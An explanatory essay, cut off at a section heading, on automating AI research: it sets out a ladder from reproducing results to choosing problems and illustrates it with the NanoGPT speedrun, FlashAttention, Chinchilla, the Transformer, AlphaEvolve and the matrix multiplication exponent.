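# The line between implementing known approaches and discovering better ones in AI research

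## How AI research works and what it means to automate it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, collecting data, writing the software that trains a model and testing what the finished model can do. Automating AI R&D means handing part of this work to AI systems. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) count any use of AI that speeds up the work as automation, with full automation, where AI systems drive the whole process, at the far end of the range.

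Measuring how much of a job AI has automated requires a list of the job's tasks, and until recently no detailed public list existed for AI research. The research group Epoch AI published a first attempt in June 2026, modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its nearest entry begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which fits almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI instead listed more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

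Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task. On its scale, 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and 5 means it works with little or no human involvement. The group concedes that the ratings are subjective and that future AI systems might make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

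### One improvement, from idea to training run

A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of text, or token, from the tokens before it. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve across a huge body of text. One component, attention, lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. Sparse attention methods compare each token with only k earlier ones, which takes about n × k comparisons. With 100,000 tokens and a k of 1,000, the count falls from five billion to a hundred million, but the program may skip a token that matters to the prediction.

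Suppose a company wants its next model to handle long documents more cheaply. It first has to decide whether to pursue that goal, because the same people and chips could go toward better data, the model's reasoning, or something nobody has proposed yet. Before any result exists, someone has to judge that long documents matter enough and that a method such as sparse attention has a fair chance of helping.

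In the design stage, the researcher turns the hunch into something testable. They decide whether the program should keep the most recent tokens, an evenly spaced sample, or a set that the model learns to pick. They also decide how large a model they need to get an informative answer, and how much lost quality would lead them to reject the idea.

The next stage is building the code and datasets. This can take much of a project's time, though researchers differ on how much. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about a very similar task, which was to replace the attention in an existing model with sparse attention, train the model a little further and measure its performance. One interviewee, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, thought that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated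 that the same task would take hours or days within a project of several months.

Running the experiment is a separate phase because large training runs break. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring and repairing runs in progress, keeping big clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service reliable once a model is answering users. Researchers then analyze the results. If the sparse model does worse than the ordinary one, the idea may be bad or the code may be wrong. One of Owen's interviewees raised this worry about delegating to AI, asking whether a researcher would conclude from an AI's report of failure that the method doesn't work or that the AI made a mistake.

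Communicating a result brings it to the people in charge of the core training run, the very large run that produces the company's next main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of AI by Epoch AI's six phases, treats inclusion in that run as the goal of much of the work. Along the way, researchers have to write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test an idea at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training. A failure at any of these steps can delay everything else. The process is also a loop, in which a promising result on a small model goes back to the decision-maker, who must choose whether to repeat the test at ten times the size.

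Owen's interviewees described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as equally vital but slow. Toner and colleagues divide the work similarly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, rank ideas and allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix the bugs. Scientists also interpret unexpected results, which is part of analysis, so this division doesn't exactly follow the order of the phases. The first two phases require the most judgment, but later ones require some too.

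Sparse attention also shows why the phases alone can't separate routine work from invention. The first team to think of it made a discovery, while a team that adds it to a model today is implementing a known approach. Yet the two projects might look much alike from the build phase onward.

### Agents, benchmarks and verifiers

A language model on its own only produces text. A research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reacts to the results with little human help. It does this through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model then writes its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the agent stops. An agent's performance therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a model with a weak harness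 can perform below its ability.

Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two that bear on research. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real software project and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the paper's results. Models have gone from low scores to near the maximum in about two years on SWE-bench and fifteen months on CORE-Bench.

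Benchmarks like these depend on a verifier, an automatic check that scores a solution. A verifier can be a test suite, a timer or a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one clear example, Anthropic gives its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against taking 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparisons between models and with the human are therefore more informative than the figure itself.

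In that test, people chose the goal and the measure of success in advance. The company in the earlier example could not have used a timer to learn that long documents were the right problem to work on. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* opens with a related gap between narrowly scoped tasks and the messier, open-ended work that makes up a job.

### Computing power and better methods

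Compute means computing power, or the number of arithmetic operations that chips can perform, and by extension the chips and time needed to perform them. The core training run and the experiments that lead to further progress both use a great deal of it, and Epoch AI notes that it is essential to both. To learn whether sparse attention works, a team has to train models with it and without it. A single small comparison could mislead, so a careful team might use three model sizes and repeat each run three times with different random starting points, which makes eighteen training runs for one idea. Agents cut the human hours in an experiment to very little, but the training still needs chips, and so do the agents themselves.

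A developer can make a better model by adding compute, with more chips or longer runs, or by using better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new method reaches the same model quality with half the operations, the developer gains as much as it would from doubling its supply of chips. Forecasters often multiply algorithmic efficiency (A) by compute supply (C) to get "effective compute", A × C.

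The formula simplifies the research behind it. A method's gain can change with the size of the model, and one of Owen's interviewees described training methods that had never worked on small models but did work on large ones. Experiments on small models can therefore miss a good idea. The two routes to a better model are also less separate than they appear in the formula, because researchers need compute to find the methods that save it.

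Automated research mainly affects A. Agents that write code and test ideas can't build a new chip factory by themselves, but they may find ways to get more from the chips a company already has.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's argument and recast it as a question about growth rates, asking how much a mind gains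 from each round of reinvesting its abilities in improving itself.

Good's argument starts from a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity, including choosing what to build. It doesn't cover the case where machines are far better at some parts of research and no better at others, which is much closer to how AI companies described their systems in 2026.

Those companies now treat some version of Good's idea as a practical matter. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's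 chief scientist hopes the industry slows down. Anthropic writes that a system able to design and develop its own successor is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Elon Musk of xAI has sounded more eager, and said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as the company improves its models.

According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others apply it only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. Good's argument depends on the stricter sense. In the looser sense, the process has been under way for years, since researchers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

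### Two phases still largely in human hands

Agents are strongest in the middle of the loop, where they build, run and troubleshoot, and weaker at deciding and designing. Even in the middle, their performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for serving models. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, and that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

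The planning figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect even an excellent planner to spend only a small share of its text on planning. Planning takes people little time too, and a good decision about what to try next may fit in a paragraph, while the code to test it runs to thousands of lines. The fact that people still set the priorities also does not show that agents would set them badly.

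Anthropic argues that whether agents can also do the first two phases may matter less than people suppose. On this view, ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents that only execute could therefore still speed up AI progress a great deal. The opposing argument is that people would limit the pace of research if they still had to choose every direction, because a process can go no faster than its slowest part. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among their workshop's experts on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. They also doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

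It is also hard to know whether agents have become good at deciding and designing. A benchmark with a verifier fixes the goal beforehand, so a high score is little evidence that an agent can choose goals well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns more generally that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. The best evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI R&D is done by AI. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined internal evidence at the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR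 had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall, even with access to the unredacted material.

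## What separates implementing a known approach from discovering a better one

Implementing means turning a known approach into working code, a trained model or an experimental result. Discovering means finding a better approach that nobody supplied and that the field had not already established for the problem. The difference lies in the history of the work, mainly in who supplied the goal, the method and the test of success.

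The supplier may be a manager, a research paper or the habits of a whole field. The questions apply to people as much as to agents. In the sparse attention example, a team today gets the goal, the method and the way to judge the result from elsewhere. The first team inherited the goal and could judge the result by the usual measures of prediction quality, but it had to devise the method, which made its work a discovery.

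### A ladder from reproducing a result to choosing the problem

Different answers to the three questions give a rough ladder, on which the researcher has more to find at each rung.

| Kind of work | What others provide | What the researcher has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a result | The goal, the method and the expected answer | Code that works |
| Carry out a specified experiment | The goal, the method and the test | The answer |
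| Optimize toward a fixed score | The goal, the test and a basic approach | Better settings |
| Combine known techniques | The goal, the test and the separate techniques | A combination that works |
| Devise a new method | The goal and usually the test | The method |
| Choose the problem | A broad purpose at most | The goal and a way to recognize success |

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, has examples of every rung. Contestants must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to the contest's record table, *modded-nanogpt*. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to three minutes by January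 2025. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a group called Recursive_SI had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in a project that used AI to improve AI.

**Reproducing a result** means reaching an earlier record again. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of the contest's records into a test of this. The agent gets the previous record's training script and sometimes a hint about the next improvement. The fullest hints describe the improvement in the style of a research paper. The agents of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the result shows that a task can be hard without requiring any discovery.

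**A specified experiment** differs because nobody knows the answer yet. A senior researcher might ask for the same small model with a different way of marking word positions, to find out how much compute the change saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments like this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changing one component at a time. Most of the changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Whoever runs such an experiment learns something new about someone else's idea.

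**Optimizing toward a fixed score** gives the researcher more freedom. For example, the researcher can adjust the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. It has settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. One contributor to the speedrun, whose post Backlist collected, cut the steps needed from 3,325 to 3,250 by choosing better settings for an optimizer already in use, without changing the approach.

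In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made progress by **combining known techniques**. They worked on a track of the contest that counts training steps and lets entrants change only the optimizer and related settings. In about 10,000 runs over two weeks, the agents got down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. They relied heavily on published optimizer variants. Combining such variants takes some judgment because their benefits overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements that would have made training 21.7 times as efficient if the gains had multiplied, but the actual figure was 7.9 times. Prime Intellect's agents tended to add parts and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removal and retuning improved the record by about 20 steps.

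Contestants **devised a new method** in October 2024, when they introduced an optimizer called Muon and the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon treats the proposed changes to a layer's weights as a matrix and evens them out so that a few strong directions don't dominate. According to varunneal, developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. This is good evidence that Muon's benefits aren't specific to the contest.

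**Choosing the problem** came first, since someone had to decide that the contest was worth holding. Keller Jordan, one of the people behind Muon, created the track that Prime Intellect's agents worked on. The main contest counts minutes, so an optimizer that needs fewer steps but spends longer on each one might lose. Jordan's track counts only steps, and there was no score for whether that was a better question to study.

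Optimizing, combining and devising can all serve the same goal and be measured by the same score, so the score can't show which of them happened. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models on the optimizer track. The best, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 and a human record that had by then fallen to 2,600. A model could reach 2,726 steps with better settings, a combination of published tricks or a new optimizer, and someone has to read its notes and code to find out which it used.

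### Results that resemble discovery

Novelty is easy to produce if the result doesn't have to work. An optimizer with its steps scrambled at random would be new, for example. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* that agents' solutions to machine learning competitions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but scored lower. Similarly, when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, its agents failed to improve on the baseline.

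Agents can also improve results without inventing anything new, for example by retuning an existing method or using a bigger model. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in which agents try to invent machine learning methods. It limits the number of weights in tasks where agents can edit the model. When the researchers lifted this limit, some agents raised their scores by enlarging the model, and a few of these entries beat the best human method.

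The contributor who retuned the speedrun's baseline warned other researchers that weak baselines can make any idea look promising. Retuning cut the baseline from 3,325 steps to 3,250, so a new optimizer that needed 3,275 steps would beat the old baseline but lose to the retuned one.

Luck can do the same in a large search, because training results vary with the random numbers a run starts from. If an agent made 10,000 runs of one unchanged method and the results followed a bell curve, the best would land nearly four standard deviations ahead of the average and might look like a breakthrough. Repeating the winning run with new random numbers guards against this mistake, and the speedrun requires results to clear a statistical threshold for the same reason. An agent might also try thousands of arbitrary changes and, by luck, find one that works every time anyone repeats it. That counts as a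 discovery, since the approach is new and better, but it's weak evidence that the agent could make another without an equally large search.

Recall is the hardest of these to rule out. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so a method that looks invented may come from an obscure paper. To guard against this, Lyu and colleagues include the strongest established methods they could reproduce among the baselines, so that an agent is unlikely to win by recalling a known one. They also turn off web search in their main experiments. These precautions should work well for famous methods, but less well when a forgotten paper's method happens to beat every baseline.

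Logs can help show whether an agent came up with an idea or found it in a source. Prime Intellect traced three optimizer ideas from their first appearance in a source the agents could see to the first run that used them. Claude picked up one of these, Contra-Muon, only after a restart, when it fetched a publicly posted contribution. Without the trace, a reader might have credited Claude with the idea. But logs cover only what an agent reads while it works, and most of a model's knowledge comes from training.

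### New to the thinker or new to history

The recall problem raises the question of who an idea has to be new to. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, while an H-creative idea (H for historical) is one that nobody has had before.

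In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. Boden considers the girl creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. She would hesitate only if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied some of the key ideas. A detailed hint to a research agent raises the same doubt, because part of the method then comes from whoever gave the hint.

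Whether it matters that an idea is new to the agent or new to the world depends on what one wants to know. An agent that worked out Muon with no knowledge of it would have shown that it can discover, and a forecaster should care about that even though Muon already exists. A company that wants a better model would gain nothing from the reinvention. In practice, it is very difficult to establish that an idea was new to a language model, because that requires knowing what the model absorbed in training. Historical novelty is easier to check, and because a model can't have copied an idea that nobody had written down, it is also indirect evidence that the idea was new to the model.

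Historical novelty doesn't require general intelligence, either. Boden mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design received a patent, which is granted only if an invention would not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

Boden also describes three ways of arriving at new ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, and transforming the style by changing one of its rules. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé transformed a style when he proposed that benzene is a ring, at a time when chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. Boden thought combining was the hardest of the three for a machine, because a computer can generate combinations forever but needs broad knowledge to pick out the few worth having. So the ladder above isn't a scale of difficulty, and combining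 known techniques well may be harder than devising a modest new one.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built their own knowledge into their programs, but general methods that used far more computation eventually overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that we want agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

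Sutton's advice was about how to build AI, but it also applies to testing a language model, which is difficult because the model already contains an enormous amount of what people have discovered. That doesn't settle whether the model can also make discoveries, since human researchers know many of other people's results too. Sutton's essay also gives no reason to look down on large searches, because it names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

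Sutton himself is skeptical of language models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, his interviewer summarizes his view as being that they can't learn on the job and that some new design will have to replace them. This objection concerns whether an agent can build on its own experience. An agent that invented a better optimizer, wrote the idea down, and forgot it by the next day would still have invented it.

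### Three hard cases

Several of the best-known advances in language models look like the use of something old, which makes them a good test of the definition.

**FlashAttention** (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is a faster way to compute attention. For a text of N tokens, a standard program computes an N × N table of comparison scores, writes it to the chip's large but slow memory, and then reads it back. FlashAttention never writes out the whole table. It loads one block of tokens at a time into the chip's small, fast memory and does the computation there.

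The obstacle is softmax, the step that turns a row of scores into weights adding up to one, because it seems to need the whole row at once. The program gets around this by keeping two running numbers for each row. One is the largest score so far, m. The other is ℓ, the sum of e^(x − m) over every score x so far. When a new block arrives with its own maximum m₂ and sum ℓ₂, the updated maximum is m′ = max(m, m₂) and the updated sum is

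ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + e^(m₂ − m′) ℓ₂.

By rescaling its partial output to match, the program ends up with exactly the answer that the full table would have given.

Programmers call this block-by-block method tiling. Dao and colleagues describe it as well established, along with their other main technique, recomputing some values instead of storing them. The softmax trick also had precedents. The new part was their diagnosis that attention was slow because of its reads and writes to memory. Other researchers had mostly tried to speed it up by reducing the arithmetic, often with approximations that ran no faster in practice. In one test, Dao and colleagues' program did more arithmetic than the standard one, 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. A survey of attention methods, *Not All Attention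 Is Equal* (2026), calls this approach a shift in perspective that treats hardware as a first-class constraint.

By the definition used here, FlashAttention was a discovery because tiling was established for other problems but not for attention. But if a manager had given an engineer the short instruction to apply tiling to attention and count memory traffic, the engineer would have been implementing a known approach, and might have written the same code.

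**The Chinchilla scaling results** concern how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is now the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the text only 1.8 times as long. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case.

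They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues took their question and measure of success from earlier work, so their study could be called a very expensive search for better settings. But a larger search with the old design might have repeated the old answer. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, on a schedule that should finish when the training does. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for every model, so their measurements from partway through a run made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped to produce the wrong rule. Gundlach and colleagues cite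 later work that attributes the error to other flaws, including the small size of Kaplan's models and the omission of some weights from the count. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other teams have replicated the equal-growth rule.

A reasonable way to decide borderline cases is to check whether a finding carries over to cases its finder never tried. If it does, it is an approach and can count as a discovery. For example, the Chinchilla result is a rule that developers can apply to models nobody has trained yet, while a better learning rate for one small model is only a setting.

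**The Transformer** replaced designs that mostly used recurrence, in which a program reads a sentence in order and each step waits for the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) took attention and most of the other main parts from earlier work, which they cite in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their main step was to remove recurrence and use attention instead, though they acknowledge a few earlier uses of attention without recurrence. The new design could process all the words of a training sentence at once. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it beat the best previous English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

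In Boden's terms this was both a combination and a transformation, because the new arrangement of old parts dropped a rule that had defined most models in the field. In an unusually frank note on who did what, Vaswani and colleagues credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with attention. Others wrote the first working versions, and Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". The proposal was simple to state, but nobody would have known it was right without the months of building and tuning.

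### A line or a gradient

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew perhaps the most famous line of this kind in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He describes most research as puzzle-solving, which he calls normal science. A field has a paradigm, a model achievement that its members imitate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and approaches to them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. In normal science the field supplies these goals, methods and tests, at least in outline, while a revolution revises them. Kuhn held that the two differ in kind rather than only in speed.

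But Kuhn's line between normal and revolutionary science is much higher than the one between implementing and discovering. In the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. The field kept the law, and in 1750 someone worked out how to apply it successfully. Kuhn says this person "discovered" how, but still counts the work as normal science. Muon and FlashAttention would surely count as normal science too. Kuhn also thought that even the best scientists spend nearly all their time on normal problems, so an agent that never started a revolution could still do most of what researchers do.

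Lyu and colleagues draw the line lower, between engineering, which improves a single fixed case through tuning, debugging and choosing among models, and a method that works beyond the setting that produced it. To test whether the distinction matters to agents, they wrote two versions of the agents' instructions, one asking for a new method and one for the best engineering. Several models, especially the weaker ones, scored higher when told to engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about the same with either version.

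The weaker models' scores suggest that implementing a known approach and discovering a better one are separate skills, while the stronger models' scores suggest that the gap closes as models improve. Equal scores don't prove equal inventiveness, though, and experts who read the submissions found that most of the supposedly new methods recombined the baselines.

A few discoveries seem to matter far more than the rest, which is another argument for drawing a line. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency by 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer and 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If so, an agent that only tunes and combines known methods is missing the most valuable part of research. However, the estimate extrapolates a long way, from models with at most 29 million weights.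 It also measures how much each advance improved efficiency rather than how unusual the thinking behind it was, and the Chinchilla rule came from careful measurement.

One argument for treating the difference between implementing and discovering as a gradient is that it is hard to say where a line would go. Boden concedes that there is no clear boundary between exploring a style and transforming it, because even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She advises asking how creative an idea is, and in what way, rather than whether it is creative.

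Anthropic makes a similar point about careers. A new employee fixes a button that someone else has reported broken, a more experienced one investigates why a network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build. People move through these stages gradually. The company suggests that research taste, the judgment of what deserves effort when no rule gives the answer, may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The analogy may be a poor one, because a model can learn from many explained jokes, whereas it may take months to find out whether a decision about what to research was right.

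The two views can both be right, because the thinking involved may change gradually while the need for people changes abruptly. In an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. However good such agents become at devising methods, people will still have to give them problems until agents can choose problems well themselves.

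Much of the argument about automated research depends on which of these activities people call discovery. Those who expect a speed-up soon can count tuning and combining as discovery. Those who expect people to remain the bottleneck mean new methods on the scale of the Transformer, or the choice of problems. Lyu and colleagues require a method that transfers. The definition here is close to theirs, but it also includes a combination of old parts if nobody had established it for the problem and it carries over to new cases. Choosing the problem is a separate ability, and an agent could make many discoveries without it.

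## Discovery on problems whose answers can be checked

AI systems have made their clearest discoveries on questions that people had already posed and that a program or a proof can settle. Researchers can therefore tell without dispute whether a result improves on earlier ones. Some of these discoveries came from a loop simple enough to describe in a few lines.

### Propose, check, keep the best and repeat

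AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-known early example. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a verifier that returns a score. The harness then goes through these steps:

1. It picks a few earlier programs from a store and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit to one of them.
3. The harness runs the edited program and the verifier scores it. Cheap tests come first, so that hopeless programs use little computing time.
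4. The harness adds the good programs to the store. It also keeps some that score lower but work differently, because a later edit may turn one of them into the best.
5. It starts again from the first step, often for thousands of rounds.

The loop can find answers nobody supplied because a verifier can check an answer without already having it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this property. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI set the problem. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the table, but checking a proposed one takes about 150 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

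When checking a proposal takes little time or compute, a system can make up for a low success rate by trying many proposals. If each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a real improvement, the chance of finding at least one improvement in 30,000 independent proposals is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 95%.

A score that rewards partial progress helps even more. Suppose a better program needs five separate changes, and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding each in any one attempt. Finding all five at once would take about ten billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the system can keep it and look for the next, which takes only about 500 attempts in total.

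The verifier also has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the bad proposals in the first example, it accepts about a hundred false improvements for every real one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a formula for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice over handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's formula, which works for matrices of complex numbers, needs 48. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searched for formulas, so the language model never had to write the formula itself. Outsiders could check the result easily. In the Lean community's chat archive, one user described expanding the formula with ordinary algebra software and confirming that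 it matched the standard definition of matrix multiplication.

This was a discovery, since people supplied the goal and the test but not the formula. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on a piece of the code that trains its Gemini models, and reported that the piece ran 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. That work was closer to optimizing toward a fixed score, which is a lower rung on the ladder, but it was more immediately useful to AI research.

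### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Strassen's trick also works on large matrices, because each entry of a 2 × 2 matrix can itself be a block of numbers. Doubling the width n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³, where 2.81 is log₂ 7. AlphaEvolve's formula lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.79.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) traces the best upper bound down to 2.371177, which researchers reached in 2026 by refining methods from the 1980s.

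OpenAI's AI-generated proofs then settled the question in about two months. A proof in late September lowered the upper bound on ω below 2.258, and another on October 2 lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

OpenAI's October proof established that faster methods exist without constructing one. Pass used its central idea to build an explicit method. The idea concerns polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Suppose we want to multiply each of the polynomials P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1} by the same polynomial A. The obvious way takes c + 1 multiplications. Pass instead forms c combinations,

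E_j = P_j − zP_{j+1},

and multiplies each of them by A. The next step is to multiply the j-th result by z^(j − 1), which only shifts its coefficients, and add everything up. The middle terms cancel in pairs, leaving

AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, the two remaining pieces occupy different powers of z. We can then read off AP₁ directly and work out the other products one after another. This saves one multiplication, but the combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving. The net gain comes from the unused powers between the two pieces, which have room for part of one more product. In total, c multiplications give c + 2 useful results.

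Pass repeats this in many variables and turns the result into a method for matrices. The method can achieve any power above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

As c grows, the two logarithms get close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

The November result is different because it concerns every possible algorithm. A loop that scores algorithms can find a faster one, but no number of tests can show that a still faster one doesn't exist. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, people could use it to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, but a separate proof shows that these networks can't get smaller than a certain limit. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in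 Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms.

On the ladder, both results count as devising a new method. People had chosen the question more than fifty years earlier, and the answer could be tested by the rules of proof. OpenAI's system supplied the approach and, in November, an answer that most of the field didn't expect. The approach also carries over to new cases, a good sign that it was more than a one-off trick. Maier notes that other mathematicians have extended the October bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual arithmetic. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm.

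### Dozens of open problems in a few months

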